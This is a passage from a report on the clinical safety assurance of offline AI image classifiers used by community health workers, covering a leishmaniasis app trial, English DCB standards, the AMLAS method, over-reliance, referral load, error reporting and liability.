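The worker decides whether the patient needs a doctor, but the app only reports whether the sore looks like leishmaniasis. In the Amazon trial, Okita and colleagues found that the app flagged about a third of the skin cancers and labelled the rest "Does not appear to be leishmaniasis". That label is correct, and the study counts it as a success, but a worker who took it to mean "no need to refer" would send home most of the people with skin cancer. The proportion is uncertain because the trial included few skin cancers, but the app was never meant to find them.

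The health service could therefore add a rule that a positive message is a reason to refer, while a negative one never cancels a referral the worker would otherwise have made. The top claim is then that patients are safer when workers use the app under this rule than when they work without it. It depends on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What usually exists today |
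|---|---|---|
| The shipped model is accurate enough on these phones | Agreement tests on each phone; sensitivity and specificity on local patients | Accuracy of the original model on stored pictures; sometimes a clinical study with one or two phones |
| Workers can take usable pictures | Share of patients left without an accepted picture when ordinary workers use the app | Accuracy figures that leave out unreadable pictures |
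| The result leads to a workable action | Share of referred patients who reach a clinic, get a diagnosis and start treatment | Number flagged; occasionally the number who went |
| Staff notice failures | An error log, and a drill that times how long a report takes to reach the developer | Very little from offline tools |
| Old versions are withdrawn | A list of phones and versions, and the result of a practice recall | Very little from offline tools |

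Good evidence for one claim can't make up for missing evidence for another.

### The English standards

England has had clinical risk management standards for health software since 2009. DCB0129 applies to the software's makers, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, makers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Organisations that deploy the software must assess and manage the risks of using it.

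The maker's safety case report links the two standards, and the maker must share it with the organisation, as the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains. The report lists the risks, the controls built into the software, and any controls that the maker has transferred to the user. For example, the maker of a retinal app might build in a blur check but rely on the clinic to provide a dark room, which the clinic may not know to do unless it reads the report.

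Health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than having to comply. The law has allowed such standards to be binding since July 2025, and to bind IT suppliers too since February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers. The consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

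In 2025, NHS England asked 11 focus groups what the standards lacked. The groups wanted to keep them mandatory but found that they didn't cover AI adequately and needed stronger monitoring once a system is in use, as well as stronger enforcement. Offline classifiers most need guidance on AI and monitoring, so following the current standards would be a sensible start but not enough.

### The AMLAS method

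AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the machine-learning part of a safety case in more detail. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide it into six stages. For the leishmaniasis app, they might look like this:

1. **Scope.** Describe the model's role and the harm it could contribute to, such as a worker sending home someone with leishmaniasis.
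2. **Requirements.** Turn that harm into a measurable target, such as a sensitivity of at least 90% on every approved phone.
3. **Data.** Show that the training and test pictures suit the target and include the skin types and sores that workers see locally.
4. **Learning.** Record how the developers trained the model and why they chose it over others.
5. **Verification.** Test the model on pictures that played no part in its development, with plenty of difficult cases.
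6. **Deployment.** Test it again on the real hardware, and monitor it in use.

Paterson and colleagues' worked example is a road-sign detector for a self-driving car. The developers train it in TensorFlow, then quantise it to run in TensorFlow Lite on a small computer. Because quantising can make the model less accurate, AMLAS requires them to repeat the verification tests on that computer.

The developers keep a log of their assumptions about the sensor, the hardware and the software libraries. If a library changes, they need evidence that the new version is compatible. For a phone app, the log should also cover the camera software.

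#### When the phone can't report home

AMLAS assumes that someone will keep monitoring the model after release. It uses "online monitoring" to mean checking the model while it runs and "offline monitoring" to mean reviewing wider changes, such as new hazards. Neither term refers to an internet connection.

A disconnected phone can check its pictures and rerun its reference images, but it can't confirm whether a patient had the disease. People have to do that, using paper slips, clinic registers and records that supervisors visit to collect from the phones. If a health service can't show that these visits happen, it has no evidence for its claim that it monitors the tool.

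Offline use makes it harder to keep the evidence for a tool's safety up to date. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) finds that safety-critical fields update their structured safety arguments through monitoring, human review and recertification. For example, ACR Assess-AI monitors imaging AI across many hospitals and clinics, and staff can review cases when accuracy falls or the AI disagrees with other findings. Offline phones could send data only in batches, perhaps monthly, so staff would be reviewing old cases.

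#### Evidence that the method works

Teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, wildfire alerts and emergency braking. After a prostate cancer tool entered clinical use, staff found that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard its designers had missed. The team then revisited its original hazard analysis. This suggests that the method can accommodate unwelcome findings, but none of these examples shows that it reduced harm to patients.

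Paterson and colleagues also acknowledge that AMLAS must be combined with guidance on the whole system. An accurate model doesn't help patients if the referral clinic has run out of medicine.

### What health workers have reported

An offline tool would have avoided the slow uploads in the Thai clinics that Beede and colleagues studied, but busy nurses would still have had to deal with dim rooms, rejected pictures and extra work.

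Six of the seven people who used the leishmaniasis app rated it easy or very easy to use, and six said it gave a result in under a minute. One had trouble reading text on the dark background. Users also asked for guidance on taking standard photographs and for information on local disease patterns. These answers can help improve the app, but they don't show whether users made better referral decisions.

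CNA's *As AI reaches rural India* (2026) describes health workers starting to use AI for tasks such as tuberculosis screening and newborn checks, and warns that the technology has to fit into the routines of workers who are already stretched. One of the tools, Wadhwani AI's Shishu Maapan, estimates a newborn's weight, length, and head and chest size from a short phone video, and is designed to work offline on basic phones. It measures rather than classifies, but its results can also lead to a referral if a baby is very small.

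According to Wadhwani AI, more than 635 community health workers have trained on the tool and recorded data on more than 3,600 newborns. If both counts cover the same period, that's fewer than six babies per worker, which is little practice. The counts also don't measure how many underweight babies the tool missed. The New Indian Express' *Andhra to leverage AI for neonatal care* (2026) reports that Andhra Pradesh has launched a pilot of similar automatic measurements. A state running such a pilot could check the results by weighing a sample of the babies on ordinary scales.

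Whitehead (2026) reports in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* that an AI system for tracking fevers agreed closely with community health workers in four Ugandan districts. High agreement is ambiguous. If a tool and a worker agree on 95 of 100 patients, the tool can change at most five decisions, and the agreement rate doesn't show which of them was right about those five. They could also both be wrong about some of the other 95. A health service would get a much clearer idea of the tool's accuracy from independent diagnoses of every patient they disagreed on and a random sample of the rest.

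Evidence from such places is scarce. Susanto and colleagues cite a review of AI evaluations in clinical settings that found 91% took place in hospitals or specialist centres, and all of them in high-income countries.

### Over-reliance on the tool

Over-reliance means accepting the tool's answer when one's own observations should have overruled it. A short, confidently worded message makes this more likely, especially for a worker with little training and a long queue. Repeated false alarms can have the opposite effect and lead workers to ignore the tool.

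The app's effect depends on how the worker combines its result with their own judgment. In a hypothetical example, a worker refers 70% of people with leishmaniasis and 20% of people with other sores when not using the app. The app has the sensitivity and specificity measured in the Amazon trial, and its mistakes are unrelated to the worker's. Among 1,000 people, 100 have leishmaniasis.

| Whom the worker refers | With leishmaniasis | Without it | Total |
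|---|---|---|---|
| Those the worker would choose alone | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Everyone the app flags, and nobody else | 92 | 584 | 676 |
| Everyone chosen by either the worker or the app | 98 | 647 | 745 |
| Only those chosen by both | 65 | 117 | 182 |

A worker who always follows the app misses eight cases, five or six of which they would have spotted unaided. The benefit of keeping the worker's own judgement looks modest here, and it would be smaller if the worker and the app tended to miss the same sores.

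If a conversion fault lowers the app's sensitivity to 20%, a worker who always follows the app finds only 20 of 100 cases. A worker who refers everyone that either they or the app would choose still finds 76. This is the strongest reason to keep the worker's judgement separate from the app's result, because a fault on an offline phone can go unnoticed for months.

The app can ask for the worker's opinion before it shows its result. This takes a few seconds per patient and gives supervisors a record of disagreements, though a busy worker may just tap the first option.

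Supervisors can also test for over-reliance before any patient is at risk by showing workers a set of pictures with some deliberately wrong app answers and counting how many the workers correct. Susanto and colleagues recommend studies with written or pictured cases as a safe first step, then trials that compare clinicians with and without the tool. They argue that comparing the AI alone with the clinician alone is not enough. In one trial they cite, AI support made no significant difference to how well emergency call operators recognised cardiac arrest.

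### What the screen should say

With only two possible messages, an app has no way to show doubt. It should have a separate message for each situation that calls for a different action:

- **The score is near the threshold:** "The app can't tell. Refer this patient, or call your supervisor."
- **The picture is still poor after two retakes:** "No result. Decide as you would without the app."
- **The sore looks unlike anything in the training pictures:** "The app can't assess this sore. Decide as you would without the app."
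- **The score is low:** "No sign of leishmaniasis found. The app doesn't check for cancer or other diseases. Refer if you are worried."
- **The phone is untested or the app has expired:** "The app can't give results on this phone."

The developer should use test data to set the range of scores that count as "can't tell". They can find the scores at which answers changed between phones, or between the original and quantised models, and make the range wide enough to include most of them. A wider range is safer but leads to more referrals. If 60 of 1,000 patients who would otherwise have been cleared fall within it, the clinic gets up to 60 more visits.

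A percentage is a poor substitute for these messages, because the worker can't tell from "53%" what to do. The developer should also test the messages outdoors, in the local language, on the cheapest approved phone.

A health service must show that people can follow the tool's advice. Susanto and colleagues give the example of a tool that is good at deciding which stroke patients need an air ambulance, but would make little difference where there are none. Likewise, "see a doctor today" is poor advice in a village where the only boat leaves on Thursdays.

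### The load on referral clinics

In the invented example, a worker who always follows the app refers 676 people instead of 250. That refers 22 more people with leishmaniasis and 404 more without it, or about 18 people without the disease for each extra case found. Some of the 404 will need a doctor for another reason, but all of them have to travel and wait.

A clinic with room for ten extra patients a day needs 25 working days to see 250 people and 68 to see 676. People with the disease wait in the same queue as everyone else, so a tool that finds more cases can delay their treatment. A health service should count the clinic's free appointments before it chooses the threshold.

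Limiting the app to bumps and ulcers, the kinds of sores most common in its training pictures, would also help. Okita and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 21.3% for these sores, compared with 68.8% for blisters, cysts, scaly patches and similar lesions. Clearer instructions on which sores to photograph could therefore prevent many needless referrals. The size of the difference is uncertain, though, because both rates fit the trial's 74 false alarms among 114 lesions only if about nine of those lesions were bumps or ulcers, which seems too few.

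In Rwanda, community health workers used a digital tool with protocols based on symptoms. *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers led digital integrated diseases* reports that this improved care in the community and reduced the burden on health facilities, but that workers need to follow patients closely to catch any who get worse. The tool didn't classify images, so the result is not evidence for image classifiers, but it suggests that a good protocol without AI is a serious alternative to them.

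### Reporting errors without a connection

NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes the need to keep a log of safety incidents, and advises general practices to report incidents to the manufacturer, the organisation that commissions their services and a national reporting service. All of this can be done on paper, but Nabatanzi's *AI powered tools transform TB detection in UG* (2026) reports that Ugandan health workers used to carry large amounts of paperwork that could get lost or be damaged by rain.

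A more robust system would keep records both on the phone and on paper. The app gives each result a short code, which the worker copies onto the referral slip. The clinic writes the diagnosis next to the code, and a supervisor later matches the slips to the phone's records. This reveals false alarms but not missed cases, because patients sent home have no slip. To find missed cases, the clinic has to ask every newly diagnosed patient whether a health worker photographed the sore earlier. Workers can also revisit cleared patients after a couple of weeks.

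Reports will still be slow. Suppose the app misses a case on 1 March, the patient reaches the clinic on 12 April, and a supervisor collects the records on 30 April. By then, a worker who tests 20 people a week will have used the app on about 170 more. Whoever finds a serious error therefore needs to telephone, on the same day, a named person with the authority to stop use of the app.

A health service can test this system before launch. A supervisor gives one clinic a made-up missed case to report and counts the days until the developer hears of it. The service can also run a practice recall, in which it tells clinics to remove an old version and counts the phones that still have it a month later.

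### Who answers for a missed case

The English standards give the maker and the deploying organisation separate jobs in managing risk. They don't settle who is liable when a particular patient comes to harm. A missed case can also have several causes:

| Why the tool missed the case | Who could have prevented it | What is often unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion damaged the model | The developer, by testing the shipped model | Whether the health service should have tested it as well |
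| The worker used an untested phone | The developer, by blocking it; the clinic, by supplying an approved one | How much blame falls on a worker who had no other phone |
| A system update changed the camera | Nobody, reliably | Whether the developer must check every update |
| A withdrawn version stayed in use | The developer, with an expiry date; the ministry or clinic, with a list of phones | Who pays for visits to phones that never connect |
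| The worker had doubts but followed the app | The ministry, with clear rules; the worker, by overruling the app | Whether the worker is protected after overruling it and being wrong |

In a poorer country, the health ministry may buy the tool, run the clinics and oversee the regulator. That may leave no independent body to ask whether the ministry checked the tool properly. An outside review by a university or another country's regulator would help if the ministry publishes it.

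Community health workers have the least control over the tool and are the easiest to blame. If managers punish them for missed cases, they are likely to stop reporting errors or to refer everyone. A written agreement before launch should therefore state that workers won't be held personally responsible if they follow the instructions, or if they overrule the app and record why. It should also name the person who investigates each case and the organisation that pays any compensation to the patient.

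### The tool against the care available without it

No tool is perfectly safe, so the health service has to compare it with what patients would get otherwise. That might be a worker's own judgement, a paper protocol, a photograph sent to a specialist later, or nothing at all. Susanto and colleagues reasonably require that a clinician do better with the tool than without it.

Studies of malaria tests show how to measure existing care. The HealthPulse app uses AI on the phone to read the lines on a malaria test strip, and *Are malaria rapid diagnostic test results stable over time* gives its accuracy as 96.8%. In Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Uganda, research assistants used the app to photograph tests soon after health workers had read them, and an outside panel then read the photographs. *Assessing the accuracy of the recording and reporting of malaria rapid diagnostic* says the researchers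 hid the AI's answers from the workers and the panel to avoid influencing them.

This design gives three readings of each test, so they can be compared directly. In an invented example of 1,000 tests, the worker misreads 60 and the app misreads 32, including 20 that both misread. A worker who always followed the app would avoid 40 errors and make 12 new ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the type of error, because missing malaria in a small child is much worse than giving an unnecessary course of tablets.

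The design has limits. *Accuracy of recording and reporting of malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Nigeria* reports that the panel recorded faint lines and blood in the result window, both of which can be harder to judge in a photograph than on the strip. In the Ugandan part, described in *Accuracy of recording of malaria rapid diagnostic test results* (2025), research staff took the pictures at 16 public health facilities. Community health workers may take worse ones. This will matter more if Medic, a maker of open-source health software, goes ahead with the plan it announced with HealthPulse's developer to put the AI into the apps that these workers use in Kenya and Uganda.

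For image classifiers, the comparison must also count how many patients reach a clinic. Suppose 100 people in a district have a treatable disease, and 20 of them would reach a clinic without any screening. An app with 92% sensitivity flags 92 of the 100. If only 29.5% of those go to the clinic, as in the Liberian eye study, 27 people get there. That is seven more than without the app, or fewer if some of the eight people it cleared would otherwise have gone.

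Raising the app's sensitivity to 97% would bring one or two more people to the clinic, while raising attendance to 50% would bring 19 more. In a district like this, money for transport or a visiting doctor would probably do more good than a better model, but a trial that counts only correct classifications would not show this.
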